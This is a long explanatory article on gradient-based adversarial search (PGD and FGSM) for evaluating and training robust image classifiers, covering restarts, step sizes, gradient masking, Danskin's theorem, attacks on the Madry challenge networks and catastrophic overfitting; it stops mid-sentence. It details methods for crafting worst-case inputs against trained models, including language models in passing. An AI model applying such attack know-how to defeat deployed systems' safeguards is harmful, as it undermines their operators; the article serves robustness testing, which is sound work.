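# Gradient-based search for worst-case inputs: steps, restarts and how much testing is enough

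## How a search for the worst input works and why its error is one-sided

Gradient-based search for worst-case inputs is a method for finding out how badly a trained system can behave. The tester takes an ordinary input, computes which small change would make the system do worse, applies that change, and repeats. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. They now use it on other systems, including language models and learned auctions (where the worst input is a bidder's most profitable misreport). Many developers also train their systems on the inputs the search finds.

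Random testing is a poor substitute for search when failures are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A search that moves towards failure has a much better chance, but it can stop short and make the system look safer than it is.

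### The objective

For an image classifier with weights θ and an image x with correct label y, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The tester fixes a set S of permitted changes δ to the image. S usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, a common ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

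Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change to one image. The expectation averages that loss over images and their labels, and the outer minimization finds the weights θ that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum. A tester holds θ fixed and tries to solve only the inner problem. Adversarial training alternates between searching for high-loss versions of a batch of images and updating the weights on them.

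The hard part is finding the inner maximum. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and even if each is set only to the top or bottom of its permitted range, there are 2^3072 candidates. Exact verifiers can solve the problem for some small networks, but they do not scale to the large ones in common use, so testers search for the worst input in those networks instead.

### The PGD update, with two steps by hand

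The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name it climbs the loss, by this rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x is the original image and xᵗ is the candidate after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient from it. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every pixel moves by the same amount α, the step size. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest end of that range. A single step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

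Two pixels are enough to follow the rule by hand. Let the image be (0.50, 0.40) on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.06. Write a and b for the changes to the first and second pixel, and suppose that the loss near this image is

$$L = 1.5 + 4a - 2b + 60ab$$

and that the classifier gets the image wrong wherever L exceeds 2. The gradient is then (4 + 60b, −2 + 60a).

At the original image the gradient is (4, −2). The first step therefore brightens the first pixel by 0.06 and darkens the second by 0.06, which gives (0.56, 0.34) and a loss of 1.644. At that point the gradient is (0.4, 1.6), so the slope for the second pixel has changed sign. The second step brightens both pixels and arrives at (0.62, 0.40). The first pixel has now moved by 0.12, more than ε allows, and the projection returns it to 0.60. The loss at (0.60, 0.40) is 1.9. Continuing in the same way gives:

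| Step | Candidate image | Gradient at that point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.40) | (4, −2) | 1.500 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.34) | (0.4, 1.6) | 1.644 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.40) | (4, 4) | 1.900 |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.46) | (7.6, 4) | 2.140 |
| 4 | (0.60, 0.50) | (10, 4) | 2.300 |

A tester who stops after two steps records this image as robust, although the third step would have made the model fail. FGSM does even worse, because its single step of 0.10 lands on (0.60, 0.30), where the loss is 1.5, the same as at the start.

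The result also depends on the starting point. A search that begins at (0.42, 0.32), also inside the permitted set, climbs to the corner (0.40, 0.30), where the loss is 1.9, and stays there because both slopes push it further into the corner. Running this search for more steps would not change the result, and the image would still appear robust.

### Why the measured figure can only be too high

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. A search tries only some of those changes. It counts an image as robust if the classifier answers correctly at every step of every restart, but it may have missed a change that causes an error. Finding such a change proves that the image is not robust.

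So the error runs in one direction, because a search may count a breakable image as robust but can never count a robust image as breakable. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right before any change, and 40 of those would survive every permitted change. If the search breaks 35 of the other 50, the tester reports a robust accuracy of 55%, when the true figure is 40%. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain that an attack yields an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack yields a tighter one. The bound applies to the images tested, and a different sample can move the figure up or down.

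Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the same argument about the loss. Average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of a model's ordinary expected loss, but the average loss that a search finds can only match or underestimate the true worst-case average. They called the gap the model's "obscurity" to that search. The tester cannot compute it without knowing the true maximum, but a stronger search run later puts a lower limit on how large it was. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, drew the practical consequence that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

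Software can loosen the bound further by discarding misclassified inputs it has already found. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last candidate of a run even when the classifier got that candidate right and had misclassified an earlier one. They called this "silent success". Four years later, Doldo and colleagues still listed three of those libraries as not checking for a success during the run.

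Results from restarts should be combined the same way, image by image. If two runs each break 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those are the same, together they break 50, so the accuracy to report is 50%. Either run alone would give 60%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image across all attacks before averaging.

### How many restarts

The first run may start at the original image, and further runs start from random points in the permitted set. Adding a run while keeping the earlier ones fixed can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the images that earlier runs broke still count as broken. The same is true of extending a run without changing its step size, provided the tester checks every candidate.

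How much restarts help depends on the shape of the loss. Imagine a search over a single number between −ε and ε. Across most of that range the loss slopes up to a wide peak of height 1.6. In one narrow stretch it slopes up to 2.4, and the classifier fails above 2. Let p be the share of starting points from which the search climbs the narrow peak, its basin, and say that p is 10%. From the remaining 90% the search ends on the wide peak however many steps it takes. With R independent random starts, the chance that at least one reaches the narrow peak is

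$$1-(1-p)^R$$

If one start succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten starts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of 29 succeeds 95%. When the chance p that one start succeeds is small, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p starts. A basin covering 1% of the starting points therefore takes about 300 starts, and one covering 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The formula also shows how measured accuracy can level off too early. Suppose that 10% of the test images have a bad input with a 10% basin, another 10% have one with a 0.1% basin, and neither group has a bad input that is easier to find. After 29 restarts, the search has broken nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. The measured accuracy has nearly stopped falling, but it is still about ten percentage points too high.

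The evidence on whether real networks have many such narrow basins is mixed. Mądry and colleagues found that the peaks PGD reached on their networks had similar heights, in which case restarts would add little. An appendix to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) suggests that restarts mattered more for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Going to 100 steps without restarts lowered its robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, for which the standard error is about 1.6 points, so some of the drop may come from the sample, though probably not all of it.

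Budgets in current papers are far smaller than that. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps and three random restarts, which would reach a 10% basin 27% of the time. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses 10 steps and five restarts at each of two step sizes for its main test, and a deeper search of 200 steps as the reference. On a pool of 20 models, one restart and five restarts gave nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.97. This gives some support for using few restarts to compare models, but it is little evidence that the figures themselves are accurate, because an error shared by all the models would not change their ranking.

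Choosing starting points uniformly at random also wastes runs. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) found that the starting directions that led to successful attacks on 11 models were far from evenly spread. The paper also argues against giving every image the same number of steps, and gives lower priority to the images that are hardest to break.

### Changing the step size

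Changing the step size changes the search path, and the new path may miss bad inputs that the old one found, so measured robust accuracy can rise or fall. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts on dozens of published models. When they raised the step size from ε/4 to 2ε, measured robust accuracy rose from 44.83% to 46.46% for the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group and fell from 66.79% to 57.31% for a model by Zhang and Wang. A step of 2ε moves every pixel from one end of its range to the other. Croce and Hein suggest that on models like the second one, this acts as a kind of informed random search that works where smaller gradient steps fail.

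The best step size also depends on ε. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, measures an attack by the relative drop it causes in a detector's ability to separate real images from generated ones. With 10 steps and ε = 8/255 (about 0.03), that drop was 64.8% for steps of 0.01, 57.6% for steps of 0.03 and 40.1% for steps of 0.05. With ε twice as large, steps of 0.03 caused the largest drop.

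A badly chosen step size can make ten steps weaker than one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for cybersecurity classifiers, where the conventional step of 0.01 was the weakest of five tested. The paper attributes this to the projection, which clips steps that overshoot. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a clipped step lands on the boundary, which is where FGSM goes. A simpler limit on any search is that K steps of size α move a pixel by at most Kα, so ten steps of 0.01 from the original input cannot reach the boundary if ε is above 0.10.

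If a schedule shrinks the step size at a rate that depends on the total number of steps, the first 100 steps of a 200-step run differ from a 100-step run. The longer run can therefore fail to find an error on an image where the shorter run found one. Keeping both sets of results and taking the worse one for the model on each image avoids this problem.

### What a search costs

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same computation per image as an ordinary training update. Training with an inner loop of K steps therefore takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eight times as much when K = 7.

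Testing is different, because the tester runs the search only once. Searching 50,000 ImageNet photographs for 1,000 steps each takes 50 million forward-and-backward passes, equivalent to going through ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs 39 times. Doldo and colleagues put the equivalent at 100 times, which is too high for 50,000 test images. Stopping work on each image at the first success can also greatly reduce the computation. With this change, their 1,000-step test on one ImageNet model took 29.1 million steps, nearly all of them on images where the search never succeeded. The median for successful searches was three steps.

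Running the same thousand steps inside a training run would take too much computation. A run that goes through ImageNet 100 times makes 128 million passes without any search. A one-step inner loop adds 128 million more, which exceeds the total for the 1,000-step test, and a 1,000-step inner loop adds 128 billion. Developers therefore train with a few steps and can test with many more. They usually leave restarts out of training as well. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several starts per update, because the search picks a new random start each time an image comes up again.

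As a result, the model learns to resist a fairly weak search. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same attack used in training is likely to overestimate its robustness, since the model may have adapted to that particular attack.

### Gradient masking

A search can fail on a model that still has bad inputs if the model's gradients no longer lead towards them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating bad inputs. Masking can be deliberate or arise by accident in training.

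*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an extreme case. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 90.2% when measured with PGD. Dividing the classifier's raw output scores by a million, which changes none of its decisions, lowered the measured accuracy to 12.9%, and using a larger step lowered it to 2.5%. The paper's own attack, which does not depend on the scale of the scores, gave 0.3% on the original classifier. The unscaled scores had made the model so confident that the computed gradient rounded to zero. Where the gradient is zero, a PGD update leaves the image unchanged, so running more steps does not help.

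## The first PGD-trained networks: 7 or 40 steps in training, more in testing

The usual practice of searching briefly in training and longer in testing goes back to Mądry and colleagues. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also released one network for each dataset for outsiders to attack, and the attacks continued for years. The later results show roughly how much the original tests missed.

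### The training budgets

On MNIST, ε was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn a black pixel dark grey. The inner loop took 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, ε was 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the inner loop took 7 steps of size 2. Each search began at a random point in the permitted set, and each image got one search per update.

Mądry and colleagues relied on a new random start each time they trained on an image, rather than on restarts. This is not quite equivalent, because the weights change between those times and no single version of the network has to withstand all the starts. The test therefore has to include any extra starts.

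Seven steps of size 2 move a pixel by at most 14, but the permitted range is 16 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other. Twenty steps are enough to cross the full range. In a separate set of tests with 100 steps, Mądry and colleagues set the step size to 2.5ε/100 so that a search could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it.

### What the longer tests found

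The MNIST network classified 98.8% of unchanged digits correctly. Mądry and colleagues then varied both the number of steps and the number of starts:

| Steps | Starts | Forward-and-backward passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The search used in training broke 5.6% of the digits, and the largest search broke 9.5%, or 70% more. Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and took 60 extra passes per image. Going from one start to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points but took 760 extra passes. Extra steps therefore lowered accuracy more per pass, though the single 100-step run still missed many errors that restarts found. Making both changes lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that extra steps and restarts mostly broke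 different images.

The larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks got 87.3% of unchanged images right. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the 7-step search used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with only the 7-step search would have overstated its robustness by at least 4.2 points. Mądry and colleagues reported no restarts for this network. They stopped at 20 steps because other settings gave no significant further drop.

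Later measurements support them on the number of steps. *ME-Net* (2019) tested a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained by the same method. The network's accuracy was 47.2% at 7 attack steps, 45.6% at 20, 45.2% at 40, 45.1% at 100 and 45.0% at 1,000. Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and going from 20 to 1,000 lowered it by only 0.6.

Restarts seem to matter more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports tests with 1, 100 and 1,000 restarts on samples of 1,000 images. Going from 1 to 100 restarts made little difference on CIFAR-10 and more on MNIST, including for PGD-trained networks. Going from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference on either. The paper presents this levelling-off as evidence that the models do not mask gradients. This evidence is weak, because restarts also stop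 helping when the gradient is zero at every starting point.

Despite its low CIFAR-10 accuracy, the larger network learned to resist the 7-step search almost completely on its training images. By the end of training, its average loss on the bad inputs from those images was 0.0218, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 98%. Most of its failures occurred because this resistance did not carry over to new images.

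### A hundred thousand restarts on ten images

Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was missing much worse inputs. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

The runs ended at many different local maxima. Pairs of maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the permitted set, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima, so these were separate peaks. Yet for each image and network, the final losses formed a tight cluster with no extreme outliers.

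From this they conjectured that a "first-order" attack, one that uses only gradients of the loss, will not find significantly higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They granted that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, but argued that these would be hard for any first-order method to find.

The evidence is strong for the ten images tested. If even 0.003% of the starting points around an image had led to a much higher peak, 100,000 runs would have found it with a probability of about 95%. Generalizing to other images is harder. Even if the five images from each dataset had been a random sample, finding no outliers would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 45% of that dataset's images having them. Models also differ, and a later section describes some whose maxima do not cluster.

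Restarts can still help when losses cluster. If the cluster for an image spans the point where the classifier starts to fail, some runs will cause a misclassification and others will not. This may explain why 20 starts lowered MNIST accuracy by 2.8 points even though the histograms had no outliers.

The loss is also an imperfect guide to whether the classifier is wrong. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below 0.69 means that the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classifier is right. Above 2.30, the correct label has less than a tenth, so the classifier is wrong. Between those values, the classifier can be right on one candidate and wrong on another with the same loss. A search that maximizes a different objective may therefore find errors that PGD on cross-entropy misses, even if it finds no higher loss.

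The MNIST network provided a counterexample to the broader claim when changes were limited by their total Euclidean length. The first version of the paper reported that the network also resisted these changes, with quite good accuracy even at a length of 4.5. In the final version, Mądry and colleagues wrote that PGD significantly overestimates robustness in this setting. High accuracy at that length was implausible because changes of that size can alter which digit a person sees. An attack that uses only the classifier's decisions, and no gradients, showed that the network was far more brittle than PGD had indicated.

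The likely cause is the network's first layer, where training left only 3 of 32 filters in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for a pixel of brightness x, so it outputs zero for every pixel darker than β/α. Small changes to dark pixels therefore have no effect, which is a real defence when no pixel may change by more than 0.3. The gradient for those pixels is also zero. If the limit is instead on the total length of the change, an attacker can change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, enough to cross the threshold, but PGD has no gradient to guide it towards those changes.

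### Danskin's theorem and the training update

Adversarial training depends on the search in a second way, because the inputs it finds determine how the weights change. Call the worst-case loss on one image, the inner maximum of the training objective, φ(θ). Each update should lower φ, but the gradient step treats the bad input that the search found as fixed, although a different input may become the worst one once the weights change. Mądry and colleagues justified the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s. Suppose that S is compact (for ordinary sets of pixel changes, closed and bounded) and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is

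$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

where S*(θ) contains every change δ that attains the maximum. If there is only one such change, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of L at that worst input. A small enough step against a non-zero gradient then lowers the worst-case loss.

A small example shows why the maximiser has to be exact. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its input can be changed in only two ways, A and B, with losses 2 − θ and 1 + 2θ. At θ = 0 the worst change is A, and raising θ would reduce the worst-case loss. If the search finds only B, the slope is 2, so the update lowers θ instead. At θ = −0.1 the loss at B has fallen from 1 to 0.8, but the worst-case loss has risen from 2 to 2.1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where the gradient at a suboptimal input is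 exactly zero, so training stops although the worst-case loss could still fall.

PGD does not guarantee an exact maximum. The networks also used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and have a kink at zero, so the smoothness condition fails too. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They expected the kinks not to matter in practice, since training would almost never land exactly on one. As for the inexact maximum, they argued that a local maximum is the exact maximum of some smaller permitted set, so the update at least lowers the loss at the bad input that the search found. This is correct but guarantees much less, as the example with A and B shows. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to PGD training, and relies instead on the method's good results in practice.

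Even if the search is exact, a training step can increase the worst-case loss. Mądry's group had derived a corollary that the gradient at any exact maximiser, if it is not zero, gives a direction in which this loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed by counterexample that the loss can rise instead, whatever the learning rate.

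When two inputs tie for the highest loss, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and inputs P and Q share the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the gradient at P changes the weights by (−2η, −η), where η is the learning rate. This lowers the loss at P by 5η but raises the loss at Q, and therefore the worst-case loss, by η. Lowering only the second weight by η would have reduced both losses.

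The corollary's proof shows that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That holds where φ is smooth, but where two inputs tie, φ can rise in both directions. Volkan Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives the simplest case in his slides (Cevher, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*). The loss there is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|, which rises on both sides of zero. This disproves the corollary but does no harm in that example, because θ = 0 is already the best value, whereas in the example with P and Q an improvement exists and the update misses it.

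Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near-ties are common. Cevher shows that searches from different starts end at inputs that are far apart but have similar losses, as Mądry's group also saw. These similar losses make PGD look reliable as a search, but they make Danskin's theorem less useful as a justification for training on one input. With a near-tie, however, a small enough learning rate avoids the problem, because the step raises the worst-case loss only when η is larger than the initial gap between the loss at P and the lower loss at Q.

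Latorre's group proposed a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method uses several bad inputs at once and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. For P and Q, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. Latorre's group reports that on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster in early training with this method than with PGD when networks had smooth activations and no batch normalization, a technique that rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and the group writes that current theory cannot explain why.

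Training also becomes less smooth because the worst input can change as the weights change. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) at x = 1. If ε = 0.6, the worst input is 0.4 when θ is negative and 1.6 when θ is positive, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ crosses zero. The jump grows with ε. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the gradients were close to zero at the end of ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training, and were larger for larger ε.

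This theory doesn't guarantee that 7 or 40 approximate steps will produce a robust network. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on bad inputs fall steadily during training, but they measured it with the same search they were training against, so attacks by other people are better evidence of robustness.

### Later attacks on the released networks

The group invited such attacks in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Each contest used a separately trained network, so its figures differ slightly from those in the paper. The weights were secret at first, so entrants had to build their bad inputs on other networks. The best attacks under that restriction lowered accuracy to 92.76% on MNIST and 63.39% on CIFAR-10. Once the weights were public, a plain 20-step PGD search reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47.04%.

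The table below gives the main results with public weights. The 2019 CIFAR-10 figure comes from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, which introduced the MultiTargeted attack.

| Network | Date | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one start | 92.52% |
| MNIST | November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| MNIST | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
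| MNIST | August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| MNIST | January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| MNIST | August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, one start | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |

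When the MNIST contest closed to new entries in May 2022, the lowest accuracy under attack was still 88.00%. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks from 2020, lowers accuracy to 44.04%, almost the same as MultiTargeted does. Both networks therefore kept most of the robustness first measured for them. The CIFAR-10 network is nevertheless weak by current standards. Networks ranked around seventh to eleventh on the RobustBench leaderboard have robust accuracies between 66.6% and 68.9%, and several of them were trained on 20 million or more synthetic images.

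The 4.5-point drop in MNIST accuracy looks more serious when counted as errors. At 88.00% accuracy, the network fails on at least 12% of the test digits. A single 100-step PGD run found failures on 7.48% of the digits, which is 62% of the known failures, and 50 restarts found 87%. On CIFAR-10, a single 20-step run found 95% of the known failures, and ten restarts found 98%. One start was therefore a reasonable test of the CIFAR-10 network but a poor one of the MNIST network.

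The conjecture that PGD is close to the best first-order search holds up fairly well here, provided that PGD gets enough starts and good settings. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* reports that carefully tuned ordinary PGD reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21%, only 0.21 points above the best result of the following two years. MultiTargeted, which runs PGD towards particular wrong classes instead of raising the cross-entropy, reached 88.36%. Square Attack reached 88.25% by random search without gradients, so masked gradients are probably not hiding many more errors under the 0.3 limit. The change of objective helped more on CIFAR-10, where MultiTargeted reduced accuracy 1.2 points further than PGD with ten restarts.

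The true figures may be even lower, because the leaderboards score each submission separately instead of taking the worst result for each image across all submissions.

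## Training with a single step: speed and sudden collapse

The fastest inner loop takes one step, which only doubles the compute of ordinary training. The standard choice is FGSM, a single PGD step of size ε from the original image.

### When one step finds the worst input

FGSM finds the worst input exactly if the loss is linear across the permitted set. The gradient is then the same everywhere, so moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the loss as much as changing that pixel can. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) shows that FGSM is also exact for linear and logistic regression, although their losses are curved.

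This guarantee does not hold for neural networks. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the loss curved so much that FGSM did not raise it, so a training update on the FGSM input would not have reduced the real weakness.

Training against FGSM can push a network towards this shape. Each update lowers the loss only at the point FGSM reached. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust across the whole permitted set, or because its gradient at the original image changes so that the step lands somewhere harmless. FGSM also computes its step from the correct label, so the pattern of pixel changes can reveal the label.

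Mądry and colleagues saw such overfitting when ε was large. Their FGSM-trained networks learned to handle FGSM inputs but had no resistance to PGD. They attributed this to the restricted set of inputs that FGSM produces. For smaller ε, they found the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar inputs.

### Random starts and the speed-up

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived one-step training by starting each step from a random point in the permitted set. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested each with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The last row is their own seven-step training run, which used the same kind of network and techniques for faster training.

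| Training search | Step size | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 min |
| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 min |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 min |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 min |
| Seven steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 min |

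Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training with a random start was as effective as PGD training. This is true when compared with the 45.8% that Mądry's group had published, but the seven-step network that Wong's group trained did 4.6 points better than their best one-step network.

The single step also accounts for only part of the speed-up. On the same hardware, the original code from Mądry's group took 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours. A smaller network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic cut seven-step training to 68.8 minutes, a factor of 72. Replacing seven steps with one made training another 5.6 times faster. Each pass through the training data became about 4.1 times faster, close to the factor of four expected from two forward-and-backward passes per image instead of eight. The rest of the gain came from making 30 passes through the data instead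 of 40.

Wong and colleagues used an exact verifier to confirm that one-step training made small MNIST networks robust at ε = 0.1. Robust accuracy was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with 40-step training. The verifier was too slow at the training value of ε = 0.3, where robust accuracy measured with PGD was 88.8% and 89.9%, respectively. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, one-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours.

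### The collapse

Both networks that ended at 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training. In this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images, while the network remains robust to the one-step search.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10. FGSM worked well at first, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above that under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23 (the 23rd pass through the training data), test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM, the search used in training, would have thought that robustness had doubled.

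*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) repeated plain FGSM training and saved the weights every 25 batches. The main drop in accuracy under attack took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In measurements of the same method taken less often, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. The rise makes sense because once FGSM stops finding bad inputs, the network is in effect training on ordinary images.

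The images failed at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin tended to fail first.

### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse by a change in the shape of the loss. FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original image holds throughout the permitted set. They tested this assumption with a measure they call gradient alignment:

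$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random permitted change, and the average is over images and η. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-pixel example, the gradient was (4, −2) at the original image and (0.4, 1.6) after the first PGD step, which gives a cosine of −0.22.

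In the CIFAR-10 run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. FGSM and PGD also stopped producing similar directions. Pan's more frequent measurements show some warning before collapse. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found better evidence about what causes the collapse by training a tiny network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, that collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so small random changes to the image switched many of the network's units on or off. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

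Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty prevented the collapse even at ε = 16/255, where one-step training otherwise ended at 0%. This supports the explanation, since the penalty acts directly on local linearity. But it requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) measured 35,944 seconds for GradAlign and 28,575 for multi-step PGD training, so GradAlign was slower there than the method it was meant to replace.

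Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that aligning the network's raw output scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results. They could also drop the alignment term and keep only the added noise.

### What random starts fix

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the pixel changes more varied. Without a random start, FGSM moves nearly every pixel to one end of its range, so the network isn't trained on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD, then moving every pixel to an end of its range before training on the image. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary ten-step training, so the variety was not necessary.

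They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average change. Some pixels start on the far side of their range and end up near their original value. With step size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

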